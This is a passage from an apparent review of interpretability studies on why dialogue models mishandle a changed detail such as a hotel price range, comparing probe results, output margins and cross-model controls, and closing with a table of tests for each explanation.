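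Villuri and colleagues distinguish this miscalibration from two other cases. If a probe succeeds but the margin is no better than chance, the readout misses the information. If both fail, the information is absent or at least not linearly readable. On a task that involved following long paths through a grid, the probe reached only 0.58 and the margin 0.54, so the model had apparently not computed the answer. Choo and colleagues did not measure margins, so their results can't show whether the problem is miscalibration or a readout that misses the information.

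In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), hidden states also added little information beyond the output. Adding them to an error detector raised its AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, where the output alone was almost sufficient, the gain was at most 0.004.

Even a large gap may be weak evidence about the model itself if any good reader could get the same information from the text. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by training the same classifier on a different model's hidden states. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, a probe on another model scored 0.990, while a probe on the model that had given the answers scored 0.964. For dialogue, a tester could check whether a second model's hidden states predict the user's current price range as well as the first model's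 do.

### Which explanation fits which model

In the small recurrent models, wrong replies most likely come from a weak decoder and a context vector that mostly reflects vocabulary, and the preference for probable sentences explains many of the vague replies. Current language models write fluently and can follow simple changes of state, so their failures more often come from using information badly. They may still have a version of the older models' training problem. As Villuri and colleagues point out, human feedback rewards fluent and confident answers without directly supervising the hidden states, which could encourage models to answer before they have all the details. None of the studies of multi-turn conversations tested this.

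The table lists a test for each explanation, using a conversation in which the user changes the price range of a hotel.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and selection favour vague replies | Keep the model fixed and rerank its candidate replies with a penalty for common ones | Replies that fit the current price range move to the top | Replies become more varied but no more relevant |
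| The decoder is too weak | Freeze the encoder and context vectors, then train the decoder for longer | Replies to new conversations use the right price | Replies stay wrong although a probe can read the price |
| The vector holds only topic words | Probe pairs of conversations with the same prices but different final decisions | No probe can tell which price is current, at any layer or position | A probe succeeds where word averages fail |
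| The model misapplies the information | Compare the probe, output scores and reply, then name the missing slot or block the outdated price | The information is readable and the intervention corrects the reply | The reply stays wrong, or blocking random text helps just as much |
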